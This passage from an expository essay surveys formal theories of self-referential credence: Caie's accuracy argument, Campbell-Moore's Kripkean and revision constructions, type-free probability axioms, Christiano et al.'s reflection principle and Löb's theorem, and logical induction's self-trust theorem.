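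An example shows how this can happen. Let B be the sentence "R(J) is at least ½", where J is a sentence equivalent to "R(J) is below ½, or R(B) is at most 0.9". The diagonal lemma provides such a J. If the agent's credence in B is above 0.9, J behaves like G, and the agent's error is at least 0.25. If its credence in B is 0.9 or less, J is true whatever the agent's credence in J, so the agent can have credence 1 in J without error. B is then true as well, and with credence 0.9 in B the agent's total error is only 0.01. By Caie's standard, the agent should therefore have some doubt about whether R(J) is at least ½, although R(J) is 1. An agent with perfect introspection can't get its error below 0.25.

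The choice of error measure matters because an agent may have to trade errors on one sentence against errors on another. Suppose it must be off by 0.5 on one sentence or by 0.3 on each of two. The two smaller mistakes have the lower total squared error, 0.18 against 0.25. But the single larger mistake has the lower total on another standard measure, minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to the truth, at 0.69 against 0.71. The two measures never conflict in this way for an ordinary claim, because an agent expects its own credence to do best on both.

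Campbell-Moore also shows that the standard can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences, as with Caie's agent, which gives ½ to G and 0 to "R(G) is below ½". It can even require negative credences. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is strictly between −0.1 and ½. A credence of −0.1 makes the sentence false and has a squared error of 0.01, while the best credence between 0 and 1 has a squared error of 0.25. Accuracy was supposed to explain why credences obey rules such as never being negative, so simply forbidding negative credences would leave that rule unexplained.

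Betting doesn't single out a better credence in G. An agent with a credence of ½ or above will pay at least $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if G is true, but G is then false. An agent with a credence below ½ will sell the same ticket for less than $50, but G is then true. Either way, a bookmaker who knows the agent's credence makes at least $50. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent should not bet according to its credences in such a case, which challenges Ramsey's idea that a credence is a disposition to bet.

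She suggests replacing Caie's standard with one in which the agent estimates the accuracy of possible credences using its current ones. If its credence in G is b, it expects a credence of c to have a squared error of b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c², which is smallest when c = b. A coherent agent that is unsure of its own credence therefore has no reason to change it. The new standard is less helpful to an agent with perfect introspection. If its credence in G is 0.3, it is certain that R(G) is below ½ and so that G is true, which gives it reason to move to 1. At 1, it has equally good reason to move to 0.

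### Sentences that never receive a value

Campbell-Moore's own solution revises both the theory of probability and the statement of introspection. It adapts Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which assigns values to sentences in stages.

Suppose an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a blue ball and tells the agent only that it isn't yellow. The first stage assigns truth values, in each possible situation, to sentences that don't mention truth or probability, such as "the ball is blue". The agent gives equal credence to the situations with a blue ball and with a red one, so the second stage can make "the probability of blue is ½" true. The third stage can make it true that the agent is certain of that sentence. Later stages add truth values but never change earlier ones, and eventually the process has none left to add.

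To settle G by this method, we would first need to know something about its probability. That requires settling G in some of the situations the agent considers possible, so the process never starts, and G never receives a value.

Some sentences have a truth value in only some situations, and their probability is a range. Suppose the agent gives credence ⅓ to each of three situations, and a sentence is true in the first, false in the second and has no truth value in the third. Its probability ranges from ⅓ to ⅔. The claim that its probability is at least 0.3 is true, the claim that it is at least 0.7 is false, and the claim that it is at least 0.5 has no truth value. The probability of G ranges from 0 to 1.

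The drawback is that "G or not-G" has no truth value and its probability also ranges from 0 to 1, whereas a coherent agent would be certain of it. This happens because an "or" sentence becomes true only when one of its halves does. "0 = 0 or G" is true because "0 = 0" is. Sentences that ultimately depend on facts unrelated to truth and probability still get a single probability and obey the usual laws.

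A variant in her thesis represents the agent's state as a set of coherent probability functions, each of which gives "G or not-G" probability 1. For example, one function might give G probability 0 and another 1. If the agent's credence in G is 0, G is true and the credence should be 1. If it is 1, G is false and the credence should be 0. Correcting each function produces the other, so the set doesn't change. Bowen also considers alternatives to a single number for G and argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about G.

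The remaining problem is introspection. In its usual form, it requires that if the probability of φ is not at least ½, the agent is certain that it isn't. When the staged process ends, Campbell-Moore counts any claim about truth or probability that it has not established as failing to hold. The probability of G is then not at least ½, because nothing established that it was. But the agent cannot be certain of this, because the sentence reporting it never received a value. Following a proposal by Johannes Stern, she restates the principle with a truth predicate:

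If the sentence "the probability of φ is not at least ½" is true, the agent is certain of that sentence.

For G, the quoted sentence is not among the truths the process established, so the principle requires nothing. Saying that an ordinary sentence is true adds nothing to it, and introspection works as before for such sentences. Campbell-Moore proves that the restated principle holds for every sentence if the agent is certain which weights it gives to the possible situations.

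She concludes that introspection is compatible with the laws of probability. That description is generous, since the laws now hold in a weaker form for sentences like G. The agent does know every exact credence it has, but it has no exact credence in G.

Campbell-Moore leaves conditional probability out of these formal languages, so we have to infer the consequences for self-deference. For an ordinary sentence, self-deference again changes nothing. "R(G) = p" has no value for any p, and the agent gives none of these sentences a definite positive probability. Exact self-deference therefore places no constraint on G, and produces neither a pull toward a number nor a reversal.

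### Values that keep changing

The revision approach keeps classical logic and lets the value of G keep changing forever. It comes from Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's theory of truth, in which we guess which sentences are true, use the guess to evaluate every sentence, replace the guess with the results, and repeat. In "Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth" (2019), Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb assign each sentence a probability that tracks how often it comes out true over these repetitions. Campbell-Moore's thesis applies the idea to sentences about probability itself.

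Start with the guess that R(G) is 0. At each later stage, let R(G) be the share of earlier stages at which G came out true:

| Stage | R(G) | Is G true? | Share of stages so far with G true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | No | ½ |
| 3 | ½ | No | ⅓ |
| 4 | ⅓ | Yes | ½ |
| 5 | ½ | No | ⅖ |
| 6 | ⅖ | Yes | ½ |
| 7 | ½ | No | 3/7 |

From the third stage on, G alternates between false and true, while the share approaches ½. Each share is an average over complete assignments of truth values, so the probabilities are coherent at every finite stage after the initial guess.

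Gupta and Belnap's process continues past the finite stages, so it needs a rule for setting the values at the limit. The usual rule keeps every verdict that has become permanent, but the verdict on G keeps changing. In "Limits in the Revision Theory", Campbell-Moore proposes keeping other lasting properties too, as long as they are preserved under limits. From the fifth stage on, the share lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and later it stays within ever narrower intervals ending at 0.5. If we keep all these properties, R(G) must be 0.5 at the limit. G is then false, and the revisions continue from there.

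Campbell-Moore acknowledges that it is hard to single out any stage as the correct one. The limits can also have odd features. In an earlier construction by Leitgeb, the final stage gives probability 1 to the claim that some number has a certain property, but probability 0 to the claim that a number up to n has it, however large n is.

Under this approach, the agent knows its own credences only after a delay. In the thesis's second version, the agent gives fixed weights to possible situations. Its credence in a sentence is the total weight of the situations where that sentence was true at the previous stage. If the agent is certain of these weights, it becomes certain at each stage of what its credence in G was one stage earlier. Its credence in G then switches between 0 and 1, so the value it is certain of is never its current credence.

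This delay does no harm for ordinary sentences, because their probabilities settle and the agent's previous probability equals its current one. For G, every coherent stage that gives R(G) ≥ ½ positive probability still has P(G | R(G) ≥ ½) = 0. The approach makes this reversal part of the process, and each report of G's probability moves the next report away from it.

### Axioms for probability that applies to itself

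One can also write down rules for an agent's probabilities, without building an interpretation, and ask which further principles they allow. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2023) do this in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, where "type-free" means that probability applies to sentences that themselves mention probability. In their base theory, every probability lies between 0 and 1, the usual rules for "not" and "or" hold for all sentences, and elementary mathematical truths have probability 1. The theory also includes Necessitation, the rule that the agent is certain of whatever the theory proves. They regard this theory as minimal and show that it proves no new mathematical facts.

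The theory becomes inconsistent if we add a modest form of introspection, where an agent that is certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ. The proof again uses λ, a sentence equivalent to "the probability of λ is below 1".

1. Suppose the agent's credence in λ is 1. By introspection, it is certain that its credence in λ is 1.
2. The theory proves that if this credence is 1, λ is false. By Necessitation, the agent is certain of that too, so it is certain that λ is false.
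3. Its credence in λ is then 0, which contradicts the supposition. The theory has therefore proved that the credence in λ is below 1.
4. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ. By Necessitation, the agent's credence in λ is 1, which contradicts step 3.

The last step works only if introspection is an axiom, because necessitation applies only to what the theory proves, and the proof of λ relied on introspection. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the result therefore rules out making introspection a principle of rationality of which every rational agent is certain, but doesn't rule out an agent that happens to be certain of all its certainties.

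The companion principle for uncertainty also produces a contradiction. Under this principle, an agent that is less than certain of φ is certain that it is less than certain. But one useful principle is consistent with the theory: if the agent is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. The agent can still be certain of something without being certain that it is.

Cieśliński and colleagues keep Necessitation and the laws of probability, and give up introspection as an axiom. They note that this agrees with Williamson's view that we are not always in a position to know our own states of mind. Someone who wants to keep introspection could reject Necessitation instead. Campbell-Moore's staged construction does this, since it does not give probability 1 to "G or not-G", a theorem of logic. Cieśliński and colleagues can't take that option in the same form, because they deliberately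 leave out the truth predicate that her axioms use. They regard it as an open question what a reasonable theory of subjective probability along those lines would look like.

The base theory neither requires nor forbids deference on ordinary sentences. One could add exact self-deference only for sentences that don't mention probability. The paper's proofs wouldn't apply to this addition, because they all depend on self-referential sentences. For G, the theory requires the same reversal as any coherent theory does.

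Strengthening the base theory can cause problems even without introspection. One natural addition is the principle that the probability of some number having a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Cieśliński and colleagues report that the resulting system is consistent but that, for some property, it proves both that some number has the property and, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the weaker theory.

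Necessitation expresses a kind of self-trust, since it makes the agent certain of each theorem individually. But the theory cannot consistently prove the general statement that the agent is certain of every theorem. Let μ be a sentence equivalent to "the theory proves μ, but the agent is not certain of μ". If the theory proved the general statement, it would refute μ, so the agent's credence in μ would be 0. The theory could then use the general statement to prove that it doesn't prove μ. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, the theory would thereby prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that.

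A conditional version comes closer to self-deference. If the claim that the theory proves φ has positive probability, the agent's credence in φ given that claim must be 1. Cieśliński and colleagues do not know whether any consistent extension of their base theory can prove this for every sentence.

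## Keeping the probability rules and blurring self-knowledge

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents the theory of Cieśliński and colleagues from proving, in a single statement, that all its own theorems hold. Löb's theorem is a closely related result about any theory T that includes arithmetic. If T proves the statement "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ.

The result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves that if it proves φ, then φ is true. Adding not-φ to T as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that T doesn't prove φ. If the larger theory were inconsistent, T would prove φ, so the larger theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

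A reasoner that believes only what T proves can therefore endorse "if I prove it, it is true" only for sentences it already proves. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the trouble this seems to cause for an AI that designs its own successor. The AI could trust the successor's proofs only if the successor used weaker mathematics, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way round this in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013). No consistent theory can contain a predicate that applies to exactly the true sentences of its own language, because of the liar paradox. Kripke's solution leaves some sentences without a truth value. In an excerpt from the paper included in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano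 and colleagues object that this can happen to any number of sentences, including many that nobody would call paradoxical. They instead give every sentence a definite probability and keep all the laws of probability. The agent gives up only perfect precision in its knowledge of its own credences.

### Knowing one's number to any precision

Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ, including those that mention R, and to all rational numbers a and b:

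if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < R(φ) < b) = 1.

An agent whose credence in φ is 0.62 is certain that this credence is between 0.6 and 0.7, between 0.61 and 0.63, and so on for every such interval around 0.62. But it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.62.

The implication runs in only one direction, but an agent can't satisfy it trivially by being certain of every interval statement, as a reader of the announcement wondered. Coherence prevents this, since R(φ) can't be between 0.1 and 0.2 and also between 0.6 and 0.7. Coherence also implies a kind of converse. If the agent gives any positive credence to R(φ) being at least a and at most b, then P(φ) is in that range. (If P(φ) were below a, for example, the agent would be certain that R(φ) was below a too.) In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the paper's authors accepts that the agent can make arbitrarily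 precise statements about its probabilities but no exact ones. He considers this a minor limitation and compares it to programming, where he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

### The existence proof

It isn't obvious that any coherent agent satisfies the principle. The proof that one does starts with a consistent theory T whose language has no symbol for R, and then adds the symbol. The next step is to consider every coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of the enlarged language that gives T's axioms probability 1.

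Let P and Q be two such assignments. Say that Q fits P if Q is certain that R behaves like P: whenever P(φ) is strictly between a and b, Q gives probability 1 to "R(φ) is strictly between a and b". An assignment satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it fits itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is such an assignment if four conditions hold:

1. The coherent assignments form a non-empty, convex and compact set. Convexity means that any mixture of two of them is also coherent. For compactness, treat each assignment as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. All such points together form a compact set, and the laws of probability pick out a closed part of it.
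2. At least one Q fits each P. Take any structure in which T is true and interpret R as P. Let Q give probability 1 to the sentences that are then true and 0 to the rest. Since T doesn't mention R, this interpretation cannot conflict with it.
3. Any mixture of two assignments that fit P also fits P, because if both are certain of a statement, so is the mixture.
4. Fitting survives limits. Suppose Q₁ fits P₁, Q₂ fits P₂, and so on, and that the two sequences converge to Q and P. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then Pₙ(φ) is too from some point on. From there, Qₙ is certain that R(φ) is in that interval, and therefore so is Q.

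The last condition explains why the principle uses open intervals. Suppose Pₙ(φ) is 0.3 − 1/n, which converges to 0.3. If Qₙ had to assign probability 1 to the exact value of Pₙ(φ), it would assign probability 0 to "R(φ) = 0.3" for every n. The limit Q would also assign it probability 0, although P(φ) is 0.3.

The first draft accidentally stated the theorem only for sentences that don't mention R. A reader pointed out that this version is trivial, since an assignment using only 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The authors replied that their proof already covered the enlarged language and that the statement was missing a prime mark. With sentences like G included, assignments using only 0 and 1 no longer satisfy it.

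### You assign this a probability below 30 per cent

The announcement illustrates the result with a sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." W is equivalent to "R(W) is below 0.3". If Q fits P, then Q's credence in W depends on P's as follows:

| P's credence in W | What Q is certain of | Q's credence in W |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | R(W) is below 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | R(W) is within any given distance of 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
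| Above 0.3 | R(W) is above 0.3 | 0 |

On a graph of the last column against the first, the line runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3, and continues along the bottom. P fits itself only where this line crosses the diagonal, which happens on the vertical stretch, at 0.3. Exact self-knowledge would remove the vertical stretch, so the line would jump past the diagonal without crossing it.

The agent's credence in W is therefore 0.3. Since W is equivalent to "R(W) is below 0.3", the agent is 30 per cent confident that R(W) is below 0.3 and 70 per cent confident that it isn't. But it is certain that R(W) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001.

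These attitudes are consistent because the agent is certain about each margin of error separately. For each whole number n, it is certain that R(W) is above 0.3 − 1/n. But it is only 70 per cent confident that this holds for every n at once, because R(W) would then be at least 0.3 and W would be false. It assigns the other 30 per cent to the possibility that R(W) falls short of 0.3 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. No real number is that small, but the usual axioms of arithmetic allow structures with extra "nonstandard" numbers larger than every ordinary whole number, and the reciprocals of those numbers are infinitesimal.

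By the same reasoning, the agent's credence in G is ½, and it is evenly divided over whether R(G) is below ½. Caie's agent has the same credence but, knowing it exactly, concludes that G is false. Christiano's agent stays coherent because it never reaches that conclusion. An outsider can still see that P(G) isn't below ½, so if R(G) stands for the agent's actual credence, G is false and a bet on it at even odds will lose.

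The principle doesn't always determine a unique credence. For example, it permits credences of 0, ½ and 1 in the truth-teller H, which is equivalent to "R(H) is at least ½". Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one suitable assignment exists, but gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### What happens to self-deference

Suppose an agent obeys the reflection principle and its credence in φ is p. Whether it meets the threshold requirement, P(φ | R(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t, depends on t:

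- If t is below p, the agent is already certain that R(φ) is above t. Supposing that R(φ) is at least t changes nothing, and its credence stays at p, which is more than t.
- If t is above p, the agent is certain that R(φ) is below t. The condition has probability 0, so the requirement doesn't apply.
- If t equals p, the answer depends on the sentence. For W at t = 0.3, the condition has probability 0.7 and makes W false, so the conditional credence is 0.

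The reversal still occurs only when the threshold equals the agent's own credence. The proof that every coherent agent violates threshold self-deference for G or not-G used t = ½, which is this agent's credence in both. If the agent could only suppose that its credence was above or below a threshold by some definite margin, however small, it would never encounter a reversal.

This avoids the paradox elegantly, but it does little to support the idea that an agent should treat its own credence like a teacher's word. The agent defers at the lower thresholds only because it already knows that it has passed them. Suppose a doctor's credence in an embolism is 0.6, and she asks what she should believe if her credence is really 0.9. If she satisfies the reflection principle, she is certain that her credence isn't 0.9, and the principle doesn't constrain what she believes on that supposition.

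### Certain and wrong by an infinitesimal

The blurring has odder effects at probabilities 0 and 1. The sentence λ, for example, is equivalent to "R(λ) is below 1". If the agent's credence in λ were below 1, the reflection principle would make it certain that R(λ) is below 1, and therefore certain of λ. So its credence in λ must be 1. The agent is then certain of λ and certain that it is less than certain of λ, which violates the introspection axiom that Cieśliński and colleagues gave up.

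The agent's credence in λ is 1. It is certain that R(λ) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on, but also certain that R(λ) is below 1. It is therefore mistaken about its own credence, but by less than any positive real number.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that every coherent agent that satisfies the reflection principle gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the whole numbers are just the ordinary ones. If R(λ) falls short of 1, it must do so by more than 1/n for some whole number n. The agent is certain that such an n exists, but also certain that it isn't 1, isn't 2, isn't 3, and so on. Cieśliński and colleagues considered this pattern almost as bad as a contradiction. It doesn't affect any finite calculation, but it is an uncomfortable belief for an agent meant to reason about mathematics.

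### Whether Löb's theorem still applies

If T is consistent, it cannot prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because this amounts to proving its own consistency. The probabilistic agent can accept a similar statement. Its credence in 0 = 1 is 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that R(0 = 1) is below 0.1. It is therefore certain of "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", which is true because its condition is false. If a version of Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would have to be certain that 0 = 1.

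The standard proof of Löb's theorem fails for this agent at the step which uses the fact that a theory that proves a sentence can also prove that it proves the sentence. The probabilistic counterpart of this step loses a little precision each time it is used. An agent that gives a sentence probability 0.9 is certain that the probability it gives is more than 0.8999, but may not be certain that it is at least 0.9. The loss can be as small as we like, but any loss at all makes the proof fail.

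Avoiding the theorem doesn't show how an AI could safely trust its successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cautions that nobody had yet worked through the case of a self-modifying agent, and that such an agent would need a version of the theory it could compute.

### From an existence proof to a procedure

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists, but not how to calculate one. Coherence alone rules out any algorithm for calculating one exactly. Suppose an algorithm could approximate a coherent agent's credences as closely as we wanted. Given any sentence of arithmetic, we could run it until it excluded either 0 or 1. It would never exclude 1 for a provable sentence or 0 for a refutable one, so we could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Logicians have shown that no algorithm can do this.

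The next best thing is a limit-computable assignment. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually get and stay as close as we like to the right probability, but we can't generally tell when they have done so. Coherence alone is achievable this way. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs coherent limit-computable probabilities for arithmetic by extending the axioms until they settle every sentence and then mixing several of these extensions.

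*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, adds the reflection principle. R now stands for the output of a particular procedure written out in the language of arithmetic, rather than being a new symbol that T leaves unconstrained. This threatens the second condition of the existence proof, because T might prove something about the procedure that conflicts with the behaviour of P, and then no assignment could fit P.

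The solution is to make the procedure unpredictable to T. The procedure first searches for a proof in T that it will not produce some finite list of outputs. If it finds one, it produces exactly those outputs. T can verify this calculation, so it would prove both that the outputs occur and that they don't. So if T is consistent, the search never succeeds, and T cannot exclude any finite list of outputs. The second condition holds again, Kakutani's theorem applies, and the procedure then outputs an assignment that fits itself. The procedure needs an oracle that can tell whether any given program will ever halt, so the result is limit-computable rather than computable.

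As the post acknowledges, this disguise undermines one of the main reasons for wanting a definite procedure, which was to let T reason about what the procedure does. A commenter replies that this matters little because the agent can observe its own outputs and condition on them, as long as it isn't dogmatically certain of falsehoods about itself. The sentence λ shows that the agent doesn't quite meet this requirement. That mistake is infinitesimal and could be dismissed, but the agent also makes a larger one.

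(Kakutani's theorem has a similar use in game theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses it to prove that reflective oracles exist. Such an oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it may answer at random when a probability lies exactly on the threshold in question. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle can say yes half the time, so that the program outputs 1 half the time.)

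### An agent that cannot believe it obeys the principle

Let C be the statement that R is coherent and that, whenever R(φ) is strictly between a and b, R assigns probability 1 to the claim that R(φ) is strictly between a and b. C is true of any coherent agent that satisfies the reflection principle, but every such agent assigns C probability 0.

Suppose that C is true and R(λ) is below 1. Then C implies that R gives probability 1 to the claim that R(λ) is below 1. That claim is equivalent to λ, so coherence requires R(λ) to be 1, which contradicts the supposition. So if C is true, R(λ) is 1 and λ is false. But the agent's credence in λ is 1, so its credence in C must be 0.

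This is a serious failure of self-trust. The agent treats its own probability for each sentence as accurate to any precision, but rejects the general claim that it is coherent and treats its probabilities this way. Researchers had hoped to build an agent that started with a small credence in its own reflection principle and became more confident by repeated conditioning. This agent can't do that, because its credence in the principle is 0 and conditioning can never raise a credence of 0.

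One could weaken C by allowing a positive margin ε. For a particular φ, a and b, the weaker claim is that if R(φ) is strictly between a and b, then R gives probability above 1 − ε to R(φ) being strictly between a − ε and b + ε. The agent is certain of every claim of this form. If it weren't, it would give positive probability to R(φ) being between a and b while R gives the wider interval a probability of at most 1 − ε. By the converse of the reflection principle, P(φ) would then be between a and b, possibly at an endpoint. The agent would therefore be certain that R(φ) is in the wider interval and that R gives this a probability above 1 − ε, which contradicts the assumption. It remains unclear whether an agent can be certain of the general statement covering all sentences. Some who have worked on the problem suspect that it can't if ε is small.

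Another option, due to Benja Fallenstein, replaces certainty about one's number with a condition on averages. The agent's expected value for R(φ) must equal P(φ), and the same must hold for its estimates of other quantities. Averaging over the possible reports shows that exact self-deference implies this condition for probabilities, but the converse fails. Suppose the agent thinks R(G) is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Its credence in G equals its credence that R(G) is below ½, which is ½, and its expected value for R(G) is also ½. The condition holds, even though the agent is sure that R(G) differs from P(G) by 0.3. If it supposes that R(G) is 0.8, its credence in G falls to 0, so the reversal is no longer confined to a single threshold.

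In return, the agent can be certain that it satisfies the condition. A proof of this, which its author presented as not yet vetted, adds a requirement to the definition of fitting. The closer P comes to satisfying the condition, the more confident any Q that fits P must be that R satisfies it. An assignment that fits itself satisfies the condition exactly, so it must be fully confident. The difficult step is showing that at least one Q still fits each P. This step fails for certainty about intervals, since a Q that accurately describes a P violating the principle must be certain of the violation. With averages, Q can mix an assignment that gives R an average satisfying the condition with one that gives R an average erring in the opposite direction from the first, so that their errors cancel and leave the average P requires. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* conjectures that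 a limit-computable version also exists.

### Choosing 5 over 10

Even very precise self-knowledge can be useless when an agent considers acts that it is certain it won't perform. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives an example. Let V be a sentence equivalent to "R(V) is below 0.1". The agent has two options:

- act A pays 10 if V is false and 0 if V is true;
- act B pays 5 whatever happens.

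The agent's credence in V is 0.1, by the same reasoning that gave 0.3 for W. Act A therefore seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent should choose it. In fact A would yield 10, because the agent's credence in V isn't below 0.1.

But suppose the agent evaluates each act by the payoff it expects given that it performs the act, and is certain it will choose B. Its credence in choosing A is then 0, so it can't calculate P(V | A) by dividing by P(A). It can instead reason about the ratio R(V and A)/R(A), since R(A) may be an infinitesimal rather than 0. The reflection principle requires the agent to be certain that R(V and A) and R(A) are both below every positive real number, but it doesn't constrain their ratio. If R(A) is an infinitesimal δ, then R(V and A) could be 0.6δ, which would make the probability of V given A 0.6.

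On that supposition, A is worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4. The agent therefore prefers B, and its certainty that it will choose B is correct. Its credences are coherent and satisfy the reflection principle, yet it has turned down 10 for 5 because of a belief it will never get to test.

Another commenter, who had run into similar problems, agrees that the principle is too weak for this kind of decision-making but explains why it is hard to strengthen. One might require the agent's beliefs to satisfy the reflection principle even when it supposes that it chooses A. The agent would then be imagining a situation in which it has accurate beliefs about its own reasoning and chooses A. But an agent that reasons this way chooses A only if A looks best, and here the agent is imagining A because it has concluded that A isn't best.

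The same commenter suggests evaluating acts without supposing that one performs them. The payoff of A is 10 if V is false and 0 otherwise, so the agent can calculate its expected value directly from R(V). The result differs from 9 by less than any given margin, so the agent chooses A. If all players in a game choose this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. The commenter believes that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some assignment satisfying the reflection principle, but had not carefully checked the proof. He isn't satisfied with the proposal, because such an agent would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as classical game theory recommends.

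## Trusting later, better-computed probabilities

An agent that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle knows its present credences almost exactly, but the principle doesn't constrain what the agent should expect from thinking longer. No program can compute such an agent's credences. Logical induction avoids both limitations. It is a program that revises its credences in mathematical sentences every day, and in the long run it largely defers to its later credences.

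### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a credence as a price. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and an agent with credence 0.6 in φ will buy or sell shares at 60 cents. A theorem prover derives consequences from some axioms and adds each theorem it finds to a list. The agent has to price sentences sensibly long before the prover reaches them.

A classical Dutch book argument requires that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit. This is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has proved a theorem can take money from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by considering only efficient traders. A computer must be able to work out such a trader's strategy for day n in time bounded by a fixed power of n. They also allow a trader to win a limited amount. A trader exploits the market only if the possible value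 of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

A trader's strategy must also be continuous, so that a small change in price causes only a small change in the trade. Otherwise a trader could profit without limit from reversing sentences, whatever their prices. Suppose there is a new version of G each day, true exactly when its price that day is below ½. A trader could make at least 50 cents every day by buying a share at any price below ½ and selling one at any other price. A continuous trader can't switch so abruptly. It might buy one share at prices up to 0.49, sell one at prices from 0.51, and change its trade evenly in between, so that it trades nothing at exactly ½.

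The algorithm for setting prices relies on this continuity. If a rule raises the price of whatever a trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under the rule. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches for fractional prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and less than $1 in total. To handle all efficient traders at once, the algorithm merges them into a single trader, limiting each one's budget and shrinking the trades of those further down the list.

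### How the market prices reversing sentences

The introspection theorem guarantees that an inductor is nearly certain of its current price to within a small margin. It applies to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, one for each day, that an efficient program can write down. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the inductor knows which side of a threshold the price is on when the price is very close to it, and reversing sentences drive the price that close.

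Let Gₙ be equivalent to "day n's price for Gₙ is below p", where p is any fixed fraction between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Gₙ converges to p. To see why, suppose the price were below p − 0.01 on infinitely many days. The sentences for those days would all be true, so a trader that bought one share in each would pay less than p per share and eventually collect $1 per share. Its profits would grow without limit. If the price were above p + 0.01 on infinitely many days, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling instead.

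Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a high-precision brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you become very confident that the claim is true, you have reason to lower your confidence, and if you become fairly confident that it is false, you have reason to raise it. By ten o'clock your credence is so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below that value, and you think there is roughly an 80 per cent chance that it will.

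This improves on the 2013 agent, whose credence in its version of G was exactly ½, so G was false and a bet on it would lose. An inductor's prices for the 80 per cent sentences fall on both sides of 80 per cent, which makes some of the sentences true and others false. The proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning to within any given distance of 80 per cent, and no efficient trader can find a bias to profit from. Someone with enough computing power to calculate each day's price precisely could still tell which sentences were true.

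### An unbiased later self can still be a bad guide

Now let R(φₙ) be the price of φₙ on some later day. The later day could be tomorrow or day 2ⁿ, as long as the agent can work out which day it is by the time it arrives. Let Eₙ be the average of a quantity's possible values, weighted by the agent's credences on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(R(φₙ)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The agent's credence today is close to what it expects its credence to be later. This is an averaged form of van Fraassen's reflection principle, for an agent that changes its mind by calculating as well as by observing.

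To see why, suppose a share in φ costs 60 cents today, while a contract that will pay the later price of φ costs 70 cents. A trader can buy the share and sell the contract, which leaves it with 10 cents. On the later day it sells the share for exactly the amount it owes on the contract, so it keeps the 10 cents as profit without needing to know whether φ is true. The bookmaker made money in essentially the same way from the doctor who did not defer to tomorrow's credence.

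However, an agent can expect its credence not to change on average and still not trust its later self. In an example from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the agent has credence ½ in φ and is confident that its later self will work out whether φ is true. But it also expects the later self to respond by moving to credence 0 if φ is true and to credence 1 if φ is false. The expected later credence is ½, so the averaged condition holds, but the agent would do best to believe the opposite of whatever its later self believes.

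### The self-trust theorem

To rule out such a later self, we need a condition on the cases in which the later credence is high. Threshold self-deference would require P(φ | R(φ) > p) ≥ p, but this fails for reversing sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition "R(φ) > p" with a gradual one. Let w be a weight that depends on the later price. It is 0 if R(φₙ) is at most pₙ, rises in a straight line above that, and reaches 1 when R(φₙ) is pₙ + δₙ. The width δₙ of this ramp is positive but can shrink towards zero. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem is then

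Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(w),

where ≳ means that if the left side is smaller than the right, the shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

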